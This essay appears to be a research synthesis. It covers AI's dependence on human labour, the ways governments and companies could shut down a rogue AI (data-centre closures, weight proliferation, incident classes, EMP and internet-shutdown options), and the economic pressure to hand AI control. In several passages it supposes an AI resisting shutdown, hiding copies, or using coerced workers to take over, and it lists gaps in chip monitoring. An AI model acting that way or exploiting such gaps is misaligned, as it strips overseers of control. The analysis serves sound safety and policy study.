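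Price may not be the main obstacle to replacing human workers with robots. According to Binder, Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing someone who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, which means 1,000 hours of work with almost no interruptions. Lee worries about a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. By then it would have done at most about $5,000 worth of work, and the owner would have to pay for the repair.

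Durability also limits how many robots can be at work at once. Once production is steady, the size of the fleet is roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. At ten million a year, robots that last five years would give a fleet of 50 million. If they lasted a week and nobody could repair them, only about 190,000 would be in service at any time. Shipment figures can't settle the argument between Cotra and Lee, because a robot counts as one shipment whether it lasts a week or ten years.

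### How quickly could production grow?

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand for them soared at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would first have to build factories, which can take as little as six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more in the West. Converting an existing car plant might take six to ten months. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world now makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of them were used for that purpose.

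According to the report, manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million, but making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

Making 30 million robots at 5 to 10 million a year would take three to six years. If the robots lasted long enough, they could match the number of AI's human workers by the mid-2030s, close to Cotra's forecast. But this scenario starts with robots that can already do most manual work, and Lee doubts they will be that capable so soon.

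Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and workers run the factories, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Binder concentrates on such robots. He calculates how fast an economy could grow if it needed no human labour and reinvested its output in more machines, using the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Physical output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

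Growth would start slowly because there are so few robots now. Binder expects total output to take several years to double after AGI arrives, but he thinks robot production could reach tens of millions of units within a few years. His calculation estimates how fast output would grow once AI can do all the industrial jobs. Lee mostly doubts how soon AI will be able to do them, which the calculation doesn't cover.

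### The last one per cent

Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with people doing the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can carry parts to it, unload lorries and fix whatever breaks. Firms would then expand production with people still involved at every stage.

Binder thinks the tasks left to people would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. He expects that engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

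This is a good reply to someone who doubts the economy could grow quickly, but it does little to rebut Lee's argument. In Binder's economy, output has grown twentyfold and everyone still works. AI would have far more factories and robots than it has now, but it would still stop if the workers died. Fast growth therefore isn't evidence that AI is becoming independent of people.

Lee calls humanoid robots "a canary in the coal mine" because a general-purpose robot that can stand in for a person could also take over the last one per cent, while more specialised machines would leave it to people. If he sees many cheap, reliable humanoids, he will take it as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the chain as evidence, but she also expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining awkward tasks. She compares them to language models. Programmers spent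 decades automating easier tasks such as chess one by one, and then language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time.

### Will AI learn what the engineers know?

Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, people might need decades to restart the world's chip plants, because the work depends on tacit knowledge. Cotra's main answer was that firms would train AI on that knowledge, and the two then argued about whether firms would bother. Lee supposed that chip plants had already automated most of their routine tasks and that the people were there to fix the machines when something went wrong. He thought replacing them would save some salaries but might not make the plants run much faster. He admitted that he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

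Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than they can easily get from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones. Collier added that efforts to make chips in America are short of trained staff. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he wondered whether the real obstacle was expertise that is hard to write down.

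If engineers are hard to replace because of what they know, AI might remove that obstacle before robots become capable. An early sign would be a new chip plant that reached normal output with inexperienced staff following an AI's instructions. The plant would need as many people as before, but almost anyone could do the work because the AI would supply the engineers' knowledge.

### Could AI skip the robots?

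The tiny self-replicating machines that Cotra would not rule out might let AI do without most ordinary robots, and they could be partly biological. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, imagines biological robots that multiply as fast as fruit flies, which can double their biomass every one to three days. In this scenario, the robots then merge, through a kind of metamorphosis, into larger creatures that could build mines and factories without a worldwide supply chain.

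Nothing like this exists, and a workforce would be an enormous step up from a swarm of flies. But Cotra finds it hard to be confident that the chance of such a breakthrough is very low, and she and Lee disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than people could achieve one. A breakthrough of this kind would also give much less warning than robots would. AI might need tens of millions of human workers until the day the new machines worked, and almost none soon afterwards.

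### How many people does AI need?

Because self-sufficiency is such a late milestone, Cotra would like someone to track a simpler quantity, the number of people needed to keep the AI population going. This means mapping the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, to find out which jobs people do and how many of those people could die without affecting the AIs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed today. Her guess isn't based on such a map, but Lee didn't dispute it.

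The number of workers needed depends on the size of the AI population. An AI willing to run fewer copies could manage with fewer workers, while the growing economy Binder describes might need every available worker.

As an illustration, suppose that AI now needs 30 million people and that the number falls at a steady rate:

| People still needed | If the number halves every year | If it halves every two years |
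|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 years | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 8 years | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 12 years | 23 years |
| 1,000 | 15 years | 30 years |

The number would have to halve about every five months to fall below one person within ten years. If it halved every two years, that would take about 50 years, which is also Lee's median. The real decline is unlikely to be this steady, and in Cotra's view much of it might happen quickly once general-purpose robots worked.

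Making people cooperate would become easier as AI needed fewer workers, long before it needed none. Tens of millions of workers live in many countries under independent governments. Lee points out that they can't all move to one place, because if AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. An AI that tried to rule these workers against their will would have to keep control almost everywhere at once. Cotra thinks that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

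However, people don't always lose power when fewer workers are needed. If only 1,000 engineers in the world could repair a machine needed to make chips, they could stop chip production by walking out, which no 1,000 miners could do. A thousand unskilled workers following an AI's instructions through an earpiece would have much less power, because the AI could find replacements among billions of other people. So anyone counting the workers AI depends on should also record how long it would take to train a replacement for each job.

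People might also deliberately try to keep AI dependent on human labour. Yamakawa suggests that humanity could use its physical abilities as a bargaining chip, and delay AI's self-sufficiency to make the bargain last longer. He warns that an AI intent on its own survival might resist the delay, causing the kind of conflict the bargain was meant to avoid.

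## Could governments and companies shut down a dangerous AI?

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats the remark as partly a joke, and Turing thought people would feel humbled even if the method worked. But turning off the power is still the obvious reply to fears about AI, because no program can run without electricity.

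Whether people would choose to turn a dangerous AI off is a separate question from whether they could. Turing's listeners probably pictured one machine in one room. Today, turning an AI off could mean any of the following:

1. Stopping a model in one building.
2. Stopping every copy that one company runs, in all the data centres it uses.
3. Stopping every copy anywhere, including copies that people have downloaded or stolen.

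Stopping a model in one building is about as easy as switching off a computer was in 1951, but it may not achieve much. As Vox points out, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once.

Shutting down every copy of a developer's AI can require help from other companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI mostly rents it from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. The big cloud companies also offer other developers' models to their own customers. Normally a developer could stop its models with a software command. If the command failed, it would have to ask several cloud companies to disconnect their machines, which would be awkward and expensive but quite possible.

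Stopping every copy of a dangerous AI worldwide could involve dozens of governments and any number of private owners. Most serious doubts about shutdown concern this case. A problem for one company can become a global one if someone copies the model before the company acts.

### Few owners, many buildings

In the last quarter of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so one government could give orders to the owners of most of the world's AI chips.

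The largest sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November 2026. It can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Colossus 2 is next with about 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with about 824. Epoch AI has no power to inspect sites. It finds them through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their capacity from the cooling equipment outside. Its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. A government with inspectors and access to electricity records could surely do better.

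But a few owners can have many buildings. In the notes to *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracks held only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of March 2026. That was 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI put the biggest site at about 690,000, or roughly 3 per cent of the world total. The ten biggest on its list had about 3.3 million between them, so closing all ten would have removed only about a sixth of the total. The rest is in smaller sites and in places that Epoch AI hasn't found. Epoch AI says that data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find.

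The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Concentrating more computing power at one site might make shutdown easier, but some of the largest new sites will be outside the United States. Epoch AI expects one of them, a Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, to reach about 2 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. OpenAI will use the site, and the Emirati company G42 will own it. An American president could ask for it to be closed, but the people able to close it would be in the Emirates.

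Closing the leading developers wouldn't stop all this hardware from running either. Epoch AI says a lot of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top laboratories, although their share may grow much larger within a few years. Outsiders have only recently learned much about who uses what. Epoch AI began publishing estimates for five leading developers in September 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

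The chip industry is also extremely concentrated, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A small number of plants make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and only a handful of suppliers provide the high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could stop the supply of new chips almost completely by closing a few plants. This would mainly limit future AI, because any AI that is already running could continue until its chips wore out.

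### Stopping training and stopping a finished model

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they one day decided to. He focuses on "catastrophically dangerous" models, which he defines as those that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

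In the plan he considers, governments ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. They move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and rival countries check that nobody is cheating. People can keep using existing AI models, on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous.

The plan focuses on training because, by Barnett's figures, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running one takes only a few. Governments might be able to monitor every cluster of 10,000 chips in the world, but monitoring every group of eight would be far more intrusive, and Barnett thinks it might be prohibitively difficult. He concludes that it would be much easier never to train a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards.

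This seems right as long as models keep roughly their present design, and it means that what Turing's switch can do depends on whether the model has been trained yet. A government can prevent a dangerous model from being trained by closing or supervising a modest number of very large buildings. Once trained, the model is a file, and the government has to find out where that file has gone.

### Copies of the file

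Anyone can download the weights of the leading open models, which take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. Training also produces many copies of a model's weights, because developers spread them over many chips and save versions along the way.

If a company finds that a model it trained is dangerous and deletes every copy, Barnett says it has no way to prove this to a rival government. Verifying deletion is an unsolved problem, and the company's own staff could have taken a copy much more easily than an outside thief. He therefore proposes that governments monitor the company's computers from then on, but admits that this might come too late.

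If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may soon have them. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to stop the spread if only a limited group had received them, but they would find it very hard to confirm they had succeeded.

An AI model stored on a hard drive can't run until somebody loads it onto suitable chips and supplies electricity, and the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. A government that closed the big data centres would greatly reduce what a hostile AI could do, even if it missed some copies. Barnett sets a stricter standard because a single surviving model might help its owner build a more dangerous one. That worry is strongest for models that can do AI research on their own.

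### Chips that nobody is watching

The number of chips that governments miss matters more than the share they find. Even if they shut down 99 per cent of those 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 200,000 would remain. If each copy of a model needed eight chips, that would be enough to run 25,000 copies, roughly the workforce of a large company. Karnofsky's example had 300 million copies, so an AI this size would be a much weaker opponent. But 200,000 chips is also twice Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model, so whoever had them could in principle train another one, provided they could connect enough of the chips.

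Barnett expects chips to spread unless governments act to prevent it. Smugglers move some, and firms legally sell others to a growing number of countries. Armed forces may keep chips at secret sites and refuse to let foreigners count them. A state that expected a worldwide ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China, so even the best public figures are incomplete for one of the countries where an accurate count matters most.

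Developers are also learning to train a single model across several separate clusters. If this works well enough, a group could combine many clusters that were each small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett suggests that governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the permitted size. Either measure would mean supervising more people and machines.

### Cheaper training every year

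Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take

C / g^t

operations after t years. Take a model that needs 10^26 operations now. At a threefold yearly gain, it would need 10^26 divided by 3^5, or 243, after five years. That is about 4 × 10^23. At a tenfold gain, it would need 10^21.

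The effect is easier to see in chips. Suppose that the model takes 100,000 chips today, and that its developers always allow the same time for training and never get faster chips:

| Yearly gain | Operations after five years | Chips after five years | Time until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | about 410 | 10.5 years |
| 10 times | 10^21 | 1 | 5 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10^17 | less than 1 | 2.8 years |

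The last column isn't a forecast, because one chip might not have enough memory for the job and nobody knows whether such gains can continue for a decade. Estimates that differ by a factor of 20 suggest that researchers don't yet measure this progress very well. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a project that now needs a giant data centre would need only a few hundred chips within five years. A government that kept its limit at 10^26 operations would then miss the projects it meant to catch.

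The table shows the falling cost of a fixed level of ability. If models that take 10^26 operations today are harmless, cheaper versions of them will be fairly harmless too. But once somebody builds the first catastrophically dangerous model, other people will need less and less hardware to build their own, even if the original is shut down. To slow this, Barnett would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. He thinks it helps that relatively few people can advance the frontier, because a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed. This advantage would mostly disappear if AI could do the research itself.

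### What governments could undo

Barnett lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued efficiency gains; new AI methods, including longer running times that make a model more capable; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI that can run autonomously |
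| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across separate clusters; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Everything in the top row is knowledge or software. Governments can seize chips and reopen negotiations, but they can't make people forget a training method. This is a problem for anyone who relies on physical control, which works on machines and buildings. One pathway can also lead to another. Barnett judges that eight of the other 14 could directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model.

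The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he gives no method for measuring them. They don't always match his text. In the table he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but in the text he writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He takes this as a reason to act early, but it also means that nobody can show how much time is left. Still, the general pattern that buildings are easier to take back than files is hard to dispute.

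### Shutting down in stages

Barnett mostly wants to prevent the emergency. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University considers what people could do once it had begun. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide, roughly in order of how much shutting each one down would harm people: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution.

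He then divides incidents into three classes according to the response they justify:

- Class 0 calls for local measures, up to closing one data centre.
- Class 1 calls for serious restrictions on infrastructure, such as closing groups of data centres, cutting network connections or disabling robots.
- Class 2 calls for an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure across a wide area, including power and production.

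There may be little middle ground between Class 0 and Class 1. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big for one data centre is unlikely to involve only two or three, because by then the AI would probably be running in many places. Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He would use them only against a threat worse than that, and only with very high confidence that the threat was real. He concedes that responders may be unable to reach that confidence quickly.

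How people should shut down AI systems also depends on whether any of the systems are resisting. If many systems are interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, but none is trying to escape control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can quickly reset. Similar mechanisms halt stock trading after a steep fall, disconnect parts of an electrical grid when the frequency goes wrong, and rapidly shut down nuclear reactors. A circuit-breaker for AI should also disconnect the system if the breaker fails.

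He recommends deliberate escalation against an AI that is working to undermine human control. Responders would move to harsher measures step by step and keep each in place until they had verified that it worked. This needs authority from the top of government, much more than circuit-breakers do. He thinks companies and governments could start installing circuit-breakers now.

Stock exchanges track share prices and grid operators track frequency, so both can decide beforehand what should trigger a cut-off. There is no equally clear measure of loss of control over AI, which weakens the comparison with reactors and stock exchanges. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, which is reasonable for one paper, but a shutdown plan can't work without them. His Class 1 measures also assume that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which he says they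 would need to check in each case.

### Last resorts

If an AI had spread so widely that nobody knew which buildings to close, governments might consider cruder measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States might be able to take quickly, alone and with worldwide effect.

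In the most violent option, the United States would detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, and the resulting electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics and power lines below. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

Nobody knows how well a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would work against an AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large computing centres may well have similar protection. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the chips. That could still hurt the AI, but people need the grid too, and they would have to be sure they were harming the AI more than themselves. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer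 concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If the authorities know where the AI is running, he says, they would do better to cut the power to that group of data centres or that region.

Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people at the outset, but it is very hard to do. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop directing traffic. Nearly all of them would have to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
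- **Names.** The authorities could close the servers at the top of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in US territory, so this may be the most practical approach. Most lookups would probably fail after a day. But the system exists mainly for people's convenience, and Vermeer doubts that losing it would hinder a capable AI much.
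- **Cables.** Workers could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet, and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but it wouldn't stop all of it.

Any of these measures would do enormous economic damage if it worked, because finance, emergency services, traffic control and much industrial equipment use the internet. None would remove the AI from the computers it was already on, so people would have to find it there and organise the search without the internet.

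Vermeer's third measure is to release specialised AI tools that would either hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These tools don't exist, and he warns that people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world. Gruetzemacher is a little more hopeful about networks, since responders could disrupt an AI without completely shutting down the internet. But the two papers aren't fully independent, because Gruetzemacher was one of Vermeer's reviewers.

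Vermeer's conclusion is bleak partly because he assumes an AI that is already deeply integrated with important systems and can survive without human maintainers, which no AI today can do. He also deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. His findings are therefore good evidence that people shouldn't count on stopping every copy of a widespread, self-sufficient AI, but they don't show that Amazon or Microsoft would have trouble closing a data centre today.

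Between those extremes, much would depend on preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND researchers ran four times, in which participants played senior US security officials after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants stressed that the government needs its capabilities and response plan in place before such a crisis. For example, a list of data centres and the telephone numbers of the people who can disconnect them would take far too long to compile during an attack.

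### Turning everything back on

Even after a successful shutdown, responders would need a safe way to end it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI, which means stopping it from acting freely, from neutralising it, which means making sure it won't resume when the machines restart. If responders restore the power and networks after only containing the AI, it may start acting freely again.

Recovery may be fairly simple after an accident. Engineers would find and disable whatever let the systems trigger one another, then restart everything in a limited "safe mode" while they check it. If the AI were hostile, they would have to search for copies that might be trying to avoid them, and they might never be certain they had found them all. Gruetzemacher suggests that the hunting tools Vermeer describes would be more useful during recovery than in the first emergency, because the tools can't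 cut off an AI's electricity or connections.

The surest method is to leave some of the infrastructure off indefinitely or to replace the networks and computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the AI had already done almost unlimited damage, because the temptation to reconnect would be very strong. He therefore wants governments to prepare for long shutdowns by securing food and medicine supplies and building backup power. How long people could endure a shutdown would depend on how many essentials they got from the machines that were switched off.

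## Would firms give AI physical control because it pays?

Firms will largely decide how many essentials come to depend on AI. They will decide one plant at a time, based on whether an AI can run the machinery more cheaply than their staff can. Together, these decisions can hand control to AI even if nobody involved wants it to have power, a worry that is much older than the computer.

Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* describes a country that gave up modern machinery after its people read a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". The treatise's fictional author argues that machines are evolving far faster than animals and will end up ruling. He expects this to happen without a revolt, because serving machines pays. Anyone who fails to adopt the best ones falls behind competitors and may be ruined. He adds that if people suddenly lost every machine, and the knowledge of how to make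 more, they would be extinct in about six weeks.

Butler had raised the theme in 1863, in "Darwin among the Machines", written for a New Zealand newspaper. The novel is a satire, and another of its imaginary authors replies that machines are only extra limbs. But it already contains the economic argument against relying on physical control to contain AI. Competition makes people adopt the machines, and dependence then stops them from giving the machines up. The Erewhonians escape by destroying everything invented in the previous 271 years, but no firm would go that far on its own.

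### From a cheaper plant to a dependent one

Suppose ten chemical plants make the same product. Each costs $200m a year to run, sells its output for $210m and makes a profit of $10m. Then one owner lets an AI run its plant, the cost falls to $180m, and the profit triples to $30m.

All but one of the other owners copy the first, and they compete for customers by cutting prices until each plant's output sells for $190m and profits are back to $10m. The owner who kept human operators now loses $10m a year and must adopt AI, sell the plant or close it. No owner earns more than at the start, because customers have received the whole saving, but none can return to human operators without making a loss.

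In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect this pressure to extend well beyond routine work to decisions about investment, suppliers and the use of resources. A firm that insisted on close human oversight might become uncompetitive. They also point out that human labour carries costs such as social security contributions, safety rules and income tax, while AI has few equivalents. Part of the $20m saving might therefore come from the tax system, and a government could remove that part.

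Skills start to disappear before the AI arrives. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, firms stop training staff for it and students stop studying it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A teenager who thinks AI will soon run chemical plants has little reason to spend years learning to run one. So even an owner who refuses AI may eventually struggle to find operators, which makes adopting AI look more necessary.

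Going back to human operators becomes more expensive each year, even if the AI never improves. In the first few months after a handover, the owner could probably rehire the old operators. After ten years, the owner would have to find and train a new crew, perhaps with nobody experienced to teach them, while still selling at $190m.

The pressure to give AI physical control varies by industry. Many electricity networks are regional monopolies whose prices a regulator approves, so they don't lose customers by keeping a fully staffed control room. The regulator could let them charge a little more to maintain manual skills, but it might equally press them to lower bills by cutting staff. Factories and haulage firms usually lack this protection from competition.

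### Who pays for the accident?

A plant owner also has to consider what happens if the AI makes a terrible mistake. Let S be the yearly saving from a handover, p the extra yearly chance of a major accident, and L the amount the firm would have to pay if it happened. A firm that cares only about its expected profit will hand over when

S > p × L

If the accident would do D of damage in total, the handover benefits society as a whole only when

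S > p × D

The two conditions differ whenever the firm pays for less than all the damage. Suppose handing control to an AI saves the firm $20m a year but adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an accident that would do $50bn of damage. If the law caps the firm's liability at $5bn, its expected cost is $5m a year, so it gains $15m a year from the handover. But the expected damage is $50m a year, of which other people bear $45m, so society's expected net loss is $30m a year.

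| Most the firm would pay | Firm's yearly gain or loss | Everyone else's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | +$15m | −$45m | −$30m |
| $10bn | +$10m | −$40m | −$30m |
| $20bn | 0 | −$30m | −$30m |
| $50bn (full liability) | −$30m | 0 | −$30m |

If the firm were liable for all the damage, it would lose $30m a year by handing control to the AI, so it would keep humans in control. But raising the cap on liability may not be enough. Doubling it to $10bn leaves the handover profitable, and in this example the cap has to exceed $20bn before the handover loses money.

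A firm may also be unable to pay even if it is fully liable. One worth $5bn can't pay for $50bn of damage, so bankruptcy caps what it pays even where the law doesn't. Compulsory insurance deals with this better, provided it covers all the damage. An insurer covering the $50bn would have to charge at least $50m a year to break even, and the firm would keep its human operators to avoid the premium. A policy that covered only the firm's capped liability would cost about $5m and wouldn't change the firm's decision.

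All this assumes that somebody knows the chance of an accident. Even under full liability, the firm would hand over control if it believed the risk was below 0.04 per cent a year, or one accident in 2,500 years. Nobody could check that figure by watching one plant. At the true rate of 0.1 per cent, a plant has about a 97 per cent chance of running for thirty years without an accident, so nearly every owner who took the risk would look sensible in hindsight.

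Insurance has another weakness if many plants use the same AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. A hundred plants with independent risks would have about one accident every ten years, and their combined premiums of $5bn a year would pay for it. If one fault made all hundred fail together, the average yearly damage would be the same, but the insurer would owe $5 trillion at once, more than any private insurer could pay. There would also be no unaffected plants to make up the lost production.

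### A loss that no court can assign

Liability makes firms pay for accidents, but people could lose physical control without an accident. If an AI runs a plant more safely than the people it replaces, liability would encourage the firm to hand over control, and insurers might charge more to firms that kept their human operators. Plants would be safer, but fewer people would be able to run them.

One firm's decision to give AI physical control barely reduces society's ability to manage without AI. The harm appears only after thousands of firms have made the same decision, and no court could identify which one went too far. A regulator could charge every firm a small amount for the human skills it lets lapse, but would have to put a price on skills that might never be needed.

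### When the economy needs people less

Kulveit and colleagues think the harm goes further than lost skills. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. For example, coffee reaches the shops because the people who want it can pay for it, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work.

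If AI did the work instead, both kinds of influence would weaken. Employers could ignore strikes by workers they didn't need, and companies would lose little from boycotts by people with little money. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to look after its citizens. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks prosperous.

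People might notice the change and still fail to stop it. Voters could try to protect jobs through the law, but companies that profited from AI would spend some of their money to influence the law and public opinion. Any success would bring them more money to spend on influence. This account does not require any AI system to plan a takeover or deceive anyone.

The account is mostly about AI replacing human thought, so it applies less directly to physical control. As long as AI still needs tens of millions of people for manual work, those people will earn wages and can stop the machines by refusing to work. Absolute disempowerment seems unlikely until robots can do most of their jobs. Relative disempowerment could start much sooner, since a firm can let AI make its decisions while people still do the manual work.

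*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because chip plants and data centres need stable governments, long supply chains and customers with money, which a society that was breaking down might not provide. But a stall in AI progress wouldn't bring back the operators who had already retired.

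### Would owning the machines be enough?

One could reply that people will still own the plants. As shareholders, they could live on the profits from the AI's work and vote to replace any AI manager they disliked.

Europe's landowners had a similar advantage before the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital, which industry badly needed, and had much of the political power. Yet over the next 100 to 200 years they became a minor force, in many countries without violence. The highest returns came from new kinds of property such as factories and railways. Landowners couldn't simply buy a share of everything new, because many of the most successful firms started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits.

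Even a small loss adds up when an economy grows quickly. Suppose that growth comes in rounds, each so large that it dwarfs the wealth that existed before, and that existing owners capture a fraction k of every round. After n rounds their share of the economy is roughly

k^n

The owners may keep getting richer while their share shrinks. If they capture 99 per cent each round, their share halves after about 69 rounds. At 90 per cent it halves after seven, and at 50 per cent it falls to about 3 per cent after five.

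This argument is weaker when applied to AI than as economic history, because the industrialists who displaced the landowners were people too. AI systems could displace humanity as a whole in this way only if they kept wealth of their own, and a firm gains little by building an AI that keeps its earnings. Governments could also refuse to let AI systems own property, although an AI might get round this by having a person hold property on its behalf.

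The gap between owners and managers is a more serious problem for physical control, and it would exist even if people owned every share. Shareholders usually know much less about a company than its managers do. If the manager is an AI that works faster than they can follow, in an industry they don't understand, their votes may give them very little control. They could vote to close a plant that no human can operate, but they couldn't run it themselves.

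### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

They had earlier looked at about 50 uses of software to predict things about individuals, such as who will commit a crime or which child is at risk. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex methods are harder to test. As an example, they cited a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

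The example is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't clearly show that people are cautious, since hospitals were using the tool when its faults were discovered.

Electricity is a better example of delay. Its gains didn't show up clearly in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around electric motors. Firms may take just as long to rebuild their plants around AI. But the factories eventually changed, and hardly any could now go back to steam. A slow handover to AI gives people more time to prepare, but it may be no easier to reverse than a fast one.

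Narayanan and Kapoor agree that competition can defeat some safeguards. If a person has to approve everything an AI does, they expect that person to start approving things without checking them, or the firm to be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer cheaper controls, such as audits, alarms that call a person when something looks wrong, fail-safes that put a machine into a safe state, and strict limits on what each system can reach. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automatic tools handle the very fast tasks while people control the plant as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

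Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is driverless cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution. It has the best safety results and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse safety results, after which it lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these differences in success. Their sample is small, at four companies including Tesla, but the explanation is plausible.

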